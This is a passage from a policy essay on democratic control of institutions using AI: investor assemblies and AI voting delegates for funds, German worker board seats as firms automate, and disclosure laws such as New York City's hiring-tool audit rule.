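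The vote, which concerned real pensions, also contained an experiment. Some members were told beforehand that 85 percent of the assembly's participants favoured expansion, which made them 8.6 percentage points more likely to vote for it. Others saw the same result described as a short survey of fellow members, with no mention of the three days of debate, and their support rose by 7.6 points. Only 36.9 percent of members who saw neither message voted to expand. The difference between the two messages' effects could easily be chance. Members were influenced by what their peers thought, but mentioning the debate, which is supposed to give an assembly its authority, made little difference.

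Nest, a British pension scheme with £60 billion, held its own assembly over two weekends in early 2026. IPE reports that 52 members, chosen by lot and balanced by income, pension size and other characteristics, made 37 recommendations. They wanted the scheme to use its ownership rights to press companies on matters such as pay and human rights, and to explore a permanent Member Council linked to its board (Nest, 2026). The recommendations are advisory, but Nest promised to publish a full response later in the year. The council could matter more than any other recommendation, because it could check whether the board kept its promises after the assembly ended.

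Both trials dealt mainly with where and how a scheme should invest, and neither let an assembly direct votes at company meetings. Doing that in an index fund would require the manager to give up voting power it already uses.

### Volunteers, lobbyists and people without savings

Hart and colleagues regard self-selection as the weakest point of their plan. In the Dutch trial, fewer than 1 percent of the people invited volunteered, a smaller share than takes part in Vanguard's voting programme. However, the trial asked for three days, a much bigger commitment than choosing a voting policy. They propose paying members properly, surveying all investors first so that the fund can match the assembly to their opinions, and letting members choose the topics after selection. Choosing topics late keeps environmentalists from volunteering specifically to discuss climate change. Matching cannot correct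 for traits that nobody measured, such as confidence in speaking to strangers.

A company might also try to influence the members. Hart and colleagues answer that members can stay anonymous until they finish, vote in secret, and have no political career for a lobbyist to advance. They also cite research finding that consulting contracts with a company influence proxy firms' recommendations about it. Bribing 150 unknown people is difficult, but a company could more easily supply the experts who advise them. An assembly on AI would need advice from people who understand the systems, and many of those people work for, or receive funding from, the companies that build AI.

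People who own no fund cannot be selected for an assembly of fund investors. Hart and colleagues concede that investors are richer and older than voters, but argue that they resemble the public more closely than today's voting specialists do. They add that a small investor loses almost nothing when a company gives up some profit for the common good, so she is free to consider the public benefit. She may then vote for policies that help an unemployed neighbour, but he still has no say in the decision. In 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, consulted people regardless of what they owned, asking 1,545 participants in four countries how generative AI should deal with its users. But they were not casting shareholder votes, so they could not remove a director who ignored them.

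### An AI delegate for every saver

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025), which Landemore also co-wrote, proposes a way to keep individual representation without asking savers to study anything. The fund would ask each saver about her background and her views on issues likely to come up, using multiple-choice and open questions, and would ask again from time to time. A language model would then read her answers alongside a proposal and estimate the probability that she would support it. Alternatively, the fund could train the model further on data about people's individual preferences.

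Finally, the fund would multiply each investor's probability by her share of the fund's money and add up the results. Here is the calculation for an imaginary fund with three investors that is voting on whether a company should let outsiders test its AI.

| Investor | Holding | Share of fund | Predicted probability of support | Contribution | Contribution after rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
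| Ana | $60,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Ben | $30,000 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Chloe | $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Total | $100,000 | 1.0 | | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Estimated support is 59 percent. The fund could split its votes in that proportion or cast them all for the proposal. But if it first rounds each probability to a yes or a no, Ana counts as a full no and estimated support falls to 40 percent. A fund that casts all its votes together would then oppose the proposal, although nobody's views have changed. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round and whether to split the votes, so whoever sets up the system can decide a close vote through a technical setting that few savers would notice.

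### Predicting a view that nobody has formed

Fulay and colleagues propose the method but do not test it on real shareholder votes. They rely on earlier research in which language models accurately predicted people's votes on new policy statements from their votes on earlier ones. Long interviews can also help models predict people's answers. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. The model predicted their answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

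Other studies that Fulay and colleagues cite found that models can predict majority groups better than minorities and can reduce people to caricatures, though detailed personal information lessens the bias. All this research dates from 2023 and 2024, so a fund could now use far more capable models. Random errors would largely cancel out across millions of savers, but an error that the model makes in the same direction for everyone would remain.

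Better models would not solve the more basic problem that savers often have no opinion to predict. Social surveys ask about subjects on which most people have some opinion, but few savers have ever considered whether an audit committee should oversee AI. Most of the Dutch participants had no opinion on sustainable investing until they had spent three days on it. An AI delegate that questioned them at the start could have recorded their willingness to give up returns, but it would have had to guess what they would conclude about particular investments.

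Fulay and colleagues hope that delegates will eventually predict how a saver would vote if she had the time and knowledge to study a proposal. Such predictions are hard to test because the saver never studies the proposal. The fund could use an assembly to partly test them, by recording its delegates' predictions for the 150 members beforehand and comparing them with the votes those members cast after hearing the evidence.

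### Managers that already vote with AI

In January 2026 the asset-management arm of JPMorgan Chase stopped using proxy firms for votes at American companies and replaced them with its own AI system, Proxy IQ. Fortune (2026) calls this the first such move by a major asset manager. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. JPMorgan uses AI to carry out its own judgement more cheaply, so the savers who invest in its funds have no more say than before. The same technology could represent them only if it took their preferences as an input.

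The day after JPMorgan's announcement, Daly of the SEC encouraged the use of AI in voting. ESG Dive reports that his conditions include transparency, auditability and human oversight of the output. He also said that AI able to cast votes should not replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). But in the same speech, he said that overriding any default setting takes a lot of effort. A portfolio manager with 3,000 meetings to cover has little time to question a recommendation, and people who review a machine's output often defer to it.

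### Voting on the company that built the delegate

Many of the companies whose use of AI most needs scrutiny also sell AI models. A delegate running on Gemini, Alphabet's model, might have to vote on whether Alphabet should report on its oversight of AI. Fulay and colleagues call AI representatives incorruptible but do not discuss who would supply the model. They warn about biased training data and many automated systems making the same mistake at once.

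A supplier could deliberately train its model to favour the supplier's own board, but the bias could also arise unintentionally. If the model learned from material that left the supplier's safety claims largely unchallenged, it might predict too little support for a proposal critical of the supplier. The supplier also writes the proxy statement that the delegate reads, so it could test several drafts on the same model and publish the one that produced the most votes for the board, which it cannot do with human savers.

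The effect of a small bias in a model's estimate of savers' views depends on how the fund votes. Suppose BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all used one model and together cast 29 percent of a company's votes. Suppose also that 52 percent of savers support a proposal, but the model estimates 48 percent. If the funds split their votes in proportion to the estimate, the proposal loses about 1.2 percent of the company's votes. If each fund casts all its votes for the side with more estimated support, the entire 29 percent moves from supporting the proposal to opposing it.

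Funds could reduce the problem by splitting their votes, and by running each proposal through models from several suppliers and investigating any disagreement. A fund could also keep one fixed version of a model whose weights are public, so that the supplier could not alter it before a meeting, though any bias from its original training would remain. For proposals about the supplier itself, a fund could ask an assembly instead of AI delegates. The assembly would also need some protection, because Hart and colleagues allow AI to facilitate its discussions and a fund might well use AI to write its briefings.

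### Checking a delegate and dismissing it

Fulay and colleagues want savers to get a notice explaining each vote and to be able to correct the AI delegate when it misunderstands them. An explanation can expose an obvious mistake, such as assuming that a saver who works at a reactor opposes nuclear power. But it is weaker evidence of why the model made its prediction, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any vote.

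A saver who needs a delegate because she cannot read hundreds of proposals could not read hundreds of explanations either. If she checked a random 20 of the 334 votes on shareholder proposals in the 2026 season, she would have about a 44 percent chance of missing all 13 that concerned AI. She would do better to look first at votes on companies that supply her delegate's model. An outside auditor could do much more by comparing delegates' predictions with real savers' votes and publishing the error rate for each topic and group of savers.

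Savers would also need to be able to dismiss a delegate, not just correct it. Fulay and colleagues treat accountability as essential to representation but describe no procedure for dismissal. At a minimum, a saver would need to be able to switch the delegate off before a meeting, know who would cast her vote instead, and take her recorded preferences to a competing service. If the only alternative were the fund manager's voting policy, switching the delegate off would return the vote to the institution the delegate was meant to check.

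An assembly's members leave after a year whether or not they did well, and a dissatisfied saver can opt out of their guidelines. But the fund manager would normally hire the assembly's organisers or the AI delegate's software supplier, and could end either arrangement. Hart and colleagues expect the largest managers to accept assemblies for fear that legislators will otherwise break up their firms or take away their votes. Without that threat or a legal duty, a manager could drop an assembly after its first unwelcome guideline. In a workplace retirement plan, the employer might also choose the delegate, and a worker who distrusted it might have to change jobs to move her savings.

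## Do worker seats on boards still work when a company has few workers?

An employee in Germany can help choose the people who oversee her company even if she owns no shares, whereas fund investors need savings before they can influence a company. This is part of codetermination, the legal right of employees to elect members of a company's board or to share in workplace decisions through a works council. A works council is an elected body of employees with legal rights to information, consultation and sometimes consent. Both rights come from working for the company, and the number of board seats employees fill depends on how many employees the company has.

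### A third of the seats, then half

Employees elect a third of a German company's supervisory board if the company has more than 500 employees, and half if it has more than 2,000. The Codetermination Act of 1976 refers to the number a company "usually" employs (worker-participation.eu, 2024), so a brief dip does not change the board. KPMG Law says regular jobs count even when agency workers fill them. CMS, another law firm, says it is unsettled whether staff abroad count.

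Parity gives workers half the seats but less than half the power. In a company with up to 10,000 employees, shareholders and workers each choose six of the board's twelve members. If a vote ends 6–6, the board votes again, and if it ties again, the chair's vote counts twice. The shareholders' side can always secure the chair, so it wins 7–6. Streeck (2007) concludes that parity "exists in name only". Göres (2026), in *50 Jahre Mitbestimmungsgesetz*, recalls that the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) opposed the 1976 Act for this reason, while the employers' confederation (BDA) opposed it as a limit on business freedom.

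Worker directors still receive the same papers as the other directors. A supervisory board can also require its consent for important decisions, which could include transferring a whole department's work to AI. The six worker directors cannot refuse consent on their own, but they can ask questions, press for conditions and force the chair to use the second vote openly. A chair has good reason to avoid that, but the reason weakens if the company stops depending on its staff's goodwill.

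### What a works council can do about AI

A works council operates in the workplace, below the board. The Works Constitution Act gives it several rights relevant to AI.

- The employer must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI and discuss how they would affect people's work.
- The council can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense. Since 2021 the Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI, so the council need not prove it.
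- The employer needs the council's consent to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends.
- The employer also needs consent for guidelines on hiring, transfers and dismissals, even if an AI system draws them up.
- A company with more than 20 employees must negotiate with the council before a major restructuring.

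If the council and the employer cannot agree on monitoring technology, the decision goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. In a restructuring, the council can use the same committee to force a social plan that compensates people who lose their jobs, but it cannot force the employer to keep those jobs.

The council therefore has the most power over AI that monitors employees and much less over AI that replaces them. An employer needs the council's consent for software that scores call-centre staff, but may not need it for a system that answers the calls itself and records nothing about any employee. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court applied the same logic to ChatGPT. It let an employer permit staff to use the chatbot through their own browser accounts without the council's consent, partly because the employer could not see what they did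 there. Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, argues that councils do their best to limit the risks of AI but that standards set above the company level are indispensable.

Many workplaces have no council. Budde, Dohmen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitbestimmung wirkt*, report that only one in three private-sector employees had one in 2024, down more than ten percentage points in 30 years. Councils play practically no role in start-ups, according to IZA's *Betriebsräte spielen in Start-ups praktisch keine Rolle* (2024), so companies built around AI from the beginning are likely to start without one. IW, an economic institute close to employers, told the German parliament that low coverage does not prove a lack of participation, since employees can have a say in other ways. That may be true of everyday working life, but employees cannot enforce an informal say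 when a manager stops listening.

### What worker directors change

Simple comparisons overstate how much workers gain from having worker directors. In Norway, Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020), in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, used administrative records to follow people between employers. Workers earned more, and their earnings were steadier, in companies with worker directors, but these companies were also larger and more unionised. Once Blandhol and colleagues accounted for size and union membership, worker directors made little if any difference, and they concluded that workers would not gain from a law requiring worker directors.

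A German reform in 1994 came close to an experiment. Until then, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. Parliament abolished this duty for corporations with fewer than 500 employees that registered on or after August 10, 1994, but kept it for most older ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared corporations that registered shortly before and shortly after the cutoff, and checked the results against limited liability companies, to which the change did not apply. Corporations with worker directors had roughly 40 to 50 percent more fixed capital, and more capital per worker, although critics of codetermination had predicted that owners would invest less if workers could claim part of the return. These corporations also outsourced less and employed a somewhat more skilled workforce, but they did not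 pay higher wages for the same work or share more of their profits with staff.

In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to board representation. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) compared changes in these companies with changes in smaller ones. The right did not make workers less likely to quit. Job security, health and wages improved slightly at most, while productivity and the companies' chances of survival rose a little. Interviews and surveys suggested that worker directors helped workers and managers share information but did not give workers more power.

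The studies from all three countries mainly concern boards on which workers hold a minority of seats, so parity, where workers hold half, could do more. *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (Kim, Maug and Schneider, 2018) found that when an industry went into a slump, German companies with parity protected their skilled employees from layoffs, and those employees accepted wages about 3.3 percent lower in return. Unskilled manual workers got no such protection. This is the best evidence that board seats can save jobs, but the slumps were temporary. A company that keeps its engineers through a bad year may still let them go when a machine can permanently do their work.

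The German finding most relevant to automation is that worker directors did not stop companies from buying more equipment per worker, and may have encouraged it. Board seats are therefore unlikely to help a union keep people in jobs that AI can do, and there is equally little evidence for employers' fear that worker directors would keep AI out.

A newer study, Rapp and Wolff (2026), looks at digital technology directly. It covers 252 companies listed in Germany from 2010 to 2020, 111 with worker directors and 141 without. It matches them with 252 companies from other European countries that had no worker directors but were similar in size, industry and diversification. Its index of digital transformation combines digital technology and patents, the share of revenue from digital products, whether the company has a chief digital officer, and the company's digital skills. Companies with worker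 directors scored significantly higher, according to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* (2026). The foundation belongs to the DGB, and the foundation's institute for codetermination funded the research.

Matching makes companies alike only in the characteristics the researchers chose. Germany's vocational training system could help its large companies digitalise with or without worker directors, and companies with good labour relations may be the ones that do not try to avoid codetermination. The data end before the spread of generative AI, and the index does not measure whether workers influenced anything. A company that replaced its service desk with software could score well on every component, although Rapp and Wolff report that digital transformation was associated with stronger employment growth.

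In the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmung*, Scholz and Armeli review 63 statistical studies of codetermination's economic effects and classify 33 percent as positive, 33 percent as neutral, 14 percent as mixed and 19 percent as negative. Seven of the eight studies of innovation and investment found benefits, but five of the six on stock market valuation found harm. A count like this gives a weak study the same weight as a strong one. Still, investors who mark down the shares of companies with worker directors apparently believe those directors cost them money, even where the companies perform well.

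### From 2,400 employees to 300

The table shows the firm as it shrinks from 2,400 German employees to 300 while its turnover stays at 600 million euros, assuming it is a stock corporation with a single site.

| Employees | Turnover per employee (euros) | Workers' share of the supervisory board | Works council members | Members free to work full time for the council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
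| 2,400 | 250,000 | Half | 19 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 300,000 | One third | 17 | 4 |
| 500 | 1,200,000 | None | 11 | 1 |
| 300 | 2,000,000 | None | 9 | 1 |

Workers lose parity after the first 400 of the 2,100 job cuts, less than a fifth of the total. They lose their remaining seats when 1,900 jobs have gone. The largest reduction in their formal power comes early, while the company still has 2,000 employees and would not yet be considered automated. The chair's second vote prevents the worker directors from voting down the cuts that will eliminate their own seats.

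When a company's headcount crosses a threshold, the board keeps its existing composition until someone completes a formal status procedure, according to Deloitte. Management, the shareholders or the works council can start this procedure. The delay may keep worker directors in place for some months, and two exceptions could keep them there permanently.

The first follows from the 1994 reform. A stock corporation that registered before August 10, 1994, and is not a family company must still give workers a third of the board seats when it has fewer than 500 employees. If the shrinking firm met these conditions, its 300 workers would keep their third. Parliament has therefore already let workers keep seats without a large headcount, though only in these older companies.

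The second is the European Company, or SE (*Societas Europaea*), a legal form under EU law whose board arrangements do not follow the German thresholds. If the firm became an SE while it had 2,400 employees, it would normally keep parity even if its workforce later shrank. According to a conference handout by ZAAR (2024), a labour law centre in Munich, such a company could escape parity by turning back into a German stock corporation, but only if its workforce had fallen below the German threshold, as it would have with 300 workers.

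As the workforce shrinks, the works council survives well after the board seats are gone. Hogan Lovells notes that employees can set one up in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, so the firm would still have one with 300 employees. The council would have fewer members, and only one could work on council business full time. That person would have to keep track of the AI systems that now do most of what 2,400 people did.

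### Losing a seat and losing a strike

A board seat and a strike can fail at different times, because the seat depends on headcount staying above a threshold, while a strike depends on the company being unable to carry on without the strikers. At 300 employees, the shrinking firm earns two million euros a year for each of them. If they are the only people who can repair the AI systems or approve large payments, a strike could stop the business in a day, as a few hundred train drivers can stop a railway. But the same strike would achieve very little if the AI supplier can do that work remotely.

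So workers could lose their seats while they can still halt the company by striking. They could also keep their seats, as in the old stock corporations, after strikes can no longer do that. Worker directors would then still supply information, which is what they seem to have contributed in Finland, but managers would have little to fear from ignoring them.

Under German law, trade unions seeking a collective agreement can call strikes, but works councils cannot. A union can therefore bargain for terms that a works council cannot demand, including limits on AI.

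SAG-AFTRA, which represents American video game performers, struck against major game companies in July 2024, chiefly over digital replicas, which are AI-generated copies of a performer's voice or appearance. The strike lasted nearly eleven months, and members approved a new contract in July 2025. The contract requires companies to disclose their plans for a replica and obtain the performer's consent. Performers can also suspend that consent during a strike, which prevents companies from using their replicas to make new material.

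The last provision keeps automation from weakening a strike, and few other contracts have a similar one. It works because a replica copies a particular person, who can refuse permission. An insurance clerk cannot withdraw her way of assessing claims from a model that learned it from thousands of clerks. The performers also won the clause while the studios still needed them, and they would have had much less leverage once the studios had learned to do without actors.

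### Companies that avoid worker directors

Many large German companies have enough employees for parity but lack it. Sick (2024) reports in *Erosion der Unternehmensmitbestimmung* that the share with parity fell from 67.5 percent in 2019 to 60.5 percent in 2022. It was just under 57 percent in 2025, according to newer figures from the same union-linked institute, which Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht* summarised in October 2026. That year, about 500 large companies had no parity. Together they had at least 3.18 million employees, around 700,000 more than in 2022. These counts leave out companies that the law exempts, such as media groups. Sick warns that the counts are minimums and that part of the rise in companies without parity from 2019 to 2022 may come from better detection.

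In 2022 at least 256 companies avoided parity legally, and another 172 ignored the law. Companies that ignore it face no serious penalty. Employees can ask a court to order a new board, but the company can then switch to a legal form that the Act does not cover. Sick reports that H&M's German arm became a partnership with a Dutch company as its general partner just as works councils were trying to get worker directors.

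The European Company (SE) is the best-known route. When a company becomes an SE, management negotiates with a special body that represents the employees. If they reach no agreement, the "before and after" principle preserves the share of board seats workers had at conversion. A company that converts with 450 employees, and therefore no worker directors, can grow to 5,000 without ever having any. Lawyers call this the freezing effect, but it does not protect a company that was already breaking the law when it converted (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022).

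Of the 87 SEs with more than 2,000 employees in Germany in 2022, only 22 percent had parity. Another 37 percent had frozen a board without worker directors, and 18 percent had frozen a one-third share. Most of the remaining 23 percent used a shelf company, an SE founded earlier without any staff. In its Olympus judgment of May 2024, the European Court of Justice held that such an SE does not have to hold the missed negotiations when it later takes control of companies with employees, unless there is abuse. Böckler Impuls (2024), the foundation's newsletter, warns that a group could use this ruling to remove existing worker directors from the board of its top company.

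Some companies have other reasons for choosing the form. In *Unternehmerische Mitbestimmung in der Societas Europaea (SE)*, a legal opinion for a foundation of family businesses, Teichmann (2022) points out that an SE can negotiate arrangements to suit its own workforce and include employees in other countries. It can also have a single board instead of two, which lets a founder chair the board and manage the business. These advantages are real, but Sick finds that about a third of the large SEs without parity have almost all their employees in Germany, so they gain little from an international arrangement.

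The two sides' reform proposals are closer than their dispute suggests. *Böckler Impuls* (2023) describes a report by the legal scholar Rüdiger Krause, who says that Germany could treat an SE as abusive if it crosses a codetermination threshold within four years of its founding. Teichmann would accept a presumption of abuse when a new SE grows past a threshold within a short time, as long as the company could rebut it. The German government formed in 2021 promised to act on the freezing effect but did not. In the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Koalitionsvertrag* (2025), the institute's director, Daniel Hay, notes that the next coalition's agreement did not mention worker directors.

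Both proposals depend on growth in staff. A company that used AI to increase its turnover tenfold but stayed at 400 employees would cross no threshold and have no need to become an SE.

The European Union is planning another company form, informally called "EU Inc.", to exist alongside the national ones. Sick (2026), in *Mitbestimmung zukünftig sichern*, expects it to open another large gap. The German parliament's research service has also warned that companies could use it to avoid parity, according to Ad Hoc News' *German Co-Determination Under Threat from EU Inc. Proposal* (2026). The Codetermination Act applies only to the German legal forms it lists, so it would not cover a new European form unless the final legislation provides otherwise.

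### The case for faster decisions

Employers object to delay as well as to worker directors. In September 2026 they called for faster procedures and for limits on works councils' involvement in some cases, so that companies could act more freely in crises and restructurings, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). They also think some of the councils' rights go too far, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). The metalworkers' union IG Metall rejected the proposals the next day and objected to treating councils' rights as a luxury (dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026)).

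AI strengthens the employers' argument. Almost all business software records who did what and when, so under the Federal Labour Court's interpretation almost any AI tool needs the works council's consent. Suppliers may change their models every few months. If each change needs a new agreement, and each disagreement goes to a conciliation committee, a German company could be using last year's system while a competitor abroad uses the current one. The company may then lose customers and cut the jobs that the council wants to protect.

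The employer and the council can avoid much of this delay with a framework agreement that settles in advance which uses are acceptable, which data the system may never evaluate, and which changes are large enough to need new talks. Routine updates can then go ahead at once. But delay is the council's main source of leverage, because an employer who can introduce the system first and negotiate afterwards has little reason to concede anything. A restructuring is the worst time to give up that leverage, because that is when a company replaces people with AI.

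*DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that Germany's national union and employer federations, the DGB and the BDA, reached a common position in December 2026 on the opportunities of AI for the economy but could not agree on the role of codetermination. The common position commits neither side to much, because employers already accepted that AI offers opportunities. An agreement on how far workers may shape its use would change what companies do.

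### Thresholds that do not count heads

The simplest fix would be to measure a company's size by its turnover. If parity applied above 500 million euros, the shrinking firm would keep six worker directors at 300 employees. German accounting law already uses a combination of turnover, assets and headcount to classify companies as large. But a turnover test could cover a wholesaler that turns over a billion euros with a small margin and a few dozen staff, and miss an international group that books its German sales in another country. Parity would be harder to avoid if it applied to any company that exceeded at least one of several limits.

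Two American bills introduced in 2018 would give workers board seats without requiring a company to have thousands of employees, so automation alone would not end the right. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act would let employees elect at least 40 percent of the directors at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Senator Tammy Baldwin's Reward Work Act would give employees a third of the seats at listed companies. Congress has passed neither bill, and the shrinking firm would be too small for Warren's to cover.

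Changing the threshold would keep the worker seats, but few employees would be left to elect anyone to them, and none if the last employee leaves. In a company with 300 employees and 600 million euros in turnover, 151 people could choose half of the board. Management decides whom to keep, and those who remain may be well-paid engineers who own shares and have profited from the cuts. They would have every right to look after their own interests, but they could hardly claim to speak for the 2,100 people who have left, let alone for the customers.

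A more modest rule would let workers keep their board seats for a fixed period after the company falls below the threshold. Under the older law for coal and steel, a company keeps its worker directors until it has not met the law's conditions for six years in a row. With the same rule, the shrinking firm's workers would keep half the board through much of the transition, when most decisions about replacing them are made. Such a delay is easy to draft and would probably meet less resistance than a new threshold, but it would do nothing for companies that start small.

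In *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras goes further and proposes governing firms through two chambers. She compares the firm to a state that began with a chamber for property owners and later added one for everyone else. Investors of capital would elect one chamber, and workers, whom she calls labour investors, would elect the other. Top management would answer to both, and major decisions would need a majority in each. Workers could therefore veto them, which they cannot do in Germany because the chair has a second vote.

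The usual objection to a second chamber is that a company may do nothing when its chambers disagree about a new AI system, and that investors may prefer companies without one. But deadlock would also push both sides to compromise, and Volkswagen has long operated with something similar. A special law requires two-thirds of its supervisory board to approve building or relocating a plant, so the worker half can block either decision. Other companies could require the same majority before handing a whole function to AI.

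Automation is a harder problem for Ferreras's proposal than deadlock. She argues that workers deserve a chamber because they invest themselves in the firm and live under its authority. As AI takes over the work, fewer people meet either condition, and customers whose claims the firm rejects would have no chamber.

This is a reason to give some seats to users or to the public. Germany's statutory health and pension insurers have governing bodies that represent the people they insure. Only about 22 percent of eligible voters took part in the 2023 elections to these bodies, and many insurers held no contest because organisations had nominated no more candidates than there were seats. Public seats avoid the turnout problem. The state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder in Volkswagen, appoints two members of its supervisory board, and voters can punish the state government if those members neglect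 voters' interests. But the government may care more about jobs and tax revenue in Lower Saxony than about customers elsewhere.

The two ideas could work together. Suppose a law reserved six of the shrinking firm's twelve seats for people other than shareholders, and gave workers one of those six for every 400 employees, rounded up. Workers would hold all six at 2,400 employees and one at 300. The other five would pass, one at a time, to customers or members of the public, perhaps people chosen by lot and paid to learn the business. Cutting staff would then change who held the six seats, but shareholders would not gain any of them. Shareholders would keep the casting vote unless the law also removed it. The new directors could not call a strike, so they would depend on the state to defend their seats.

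## Does compulsory disclosure change how institutions use AI?

Impact disclosure requires an organisation to publish its effects on people as well as its financial results. It doesn't change who sits on the board or who can vote, so it usually meets less resistance than putting workers on the board or giving a trust control. Lawmakers have begun to apply it to AI. Some employers must publish audits of their hiring software, some must tell the state whether automation contributed to layoffs, and Canadian government departments must assess any system that makes decisions about people before using it.

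Publishing a fact does not oblige anyone to act on it. Suppose an insurer's AI system wrongly rejects one claim in twenty. A disclosure law helps the customers only if five steps happen in order.

- The insurer measures the errors. It may learn of them only from customers who appeal, and many people never do.
- It publishes the result. It might instead decide that the law does not cover its system, or report an average that mixes difficult claims with trivial ones.
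- Somebody reads the figure and understands what it means.
- The reader acts on it, for example by changing insurer, selling shares, suing or opening an investigation.
- The insurer fixes the system. If the reaction costs it little, it may just improve the wording of next year's report.

If each of five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about a third of the time. Usually one step is much less likely to succeed than the rest, and a law that improves a different step achieves little.

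### Mines, pay gaps and heart surgeons

American mines provide some of the best evidence that disclosure can change conduct. Since 2010, mine owners that file reports with the SEC have had to include their mines' safety violations in those reports. The government already posted the same records online, so the law only brought them to different readers. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners do not report to the SEC. In the mines covered by the law, safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines. Labour productivity also fell by about 0.9 percent, so the improvement probably cost the companies money. Part of the difference could have another explanation, because an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine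 killed 29 people in 2010, and companies that report to the SEC may have reacted to it more strongly than others.

Federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and write the citations themselves, so the mining company does not choose what to measure. Most uses of AI lack this advantage. Disclosure brought the citations to a new audience, investors, who could sell their shares regardless of how many miners the company employed.

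Disclosure can also work through employees. A 2006 Danish law required companies with at least 35 employees to give staff wage statistics broken down by gender. Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* that the pay gap narrowed by about two percentage points, or 13 percent of its earlier size, mainly because men's pay rose more slowly. Employees who dislike what they read can complain or leave, but this matters less to an employer that no longer needs many workers.

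Publishing figures can also do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that doctors and hospitals responded partly by choosing healthier patients for surgery, and that sicker patients fared worse. An insurer that had to publish its AI system's error rate could similarly lower that rate by making it harder to appeal, since errors that nobody challenges may never be counted.

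### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year (Mayuga, 2025). An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, and the employer posts a summary online. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

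If a tool advances 40 percent of the men who apply and 30 percent of the women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it.

Few employers publish audits or notices. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the tool. The rates were similarly low among the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, where the students found 14 reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find by November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They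 found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, whereas an industry report they cite puts the use of such tools in the Fortune 500 above 98 percent.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit. An employer can avoid the duty by telling recruiters to give the software's score the same weight as the interview, and applicants cannot see whether the recruiters do so. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law, a situation called "null compliance".

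Employers also have a financial reason to withhold their audits. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with a poor ratio could help the plaintiffs. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, but Consumer Reports notes that other research suggests many hiring tools fall below that level. The most likely explanation is that employers are withholding the bad results.

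The city did little to check whether companies complied. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed two years of the city's enforcement and called it ineffective in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city staff looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent never reached the responsible department. City staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

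The law did change some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using automated hiring tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the human recruiters who replaced the software may be more or less biased than it was, and no law makes employers publish their recruiters' impact ratios.

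Disclosure by public agencies is also hard to interpret. A separate state audit in 2026 criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. Residents cannot tell from a longer list whether agencies are reporting more honestly or using more AI.

### The box that no employer ticked

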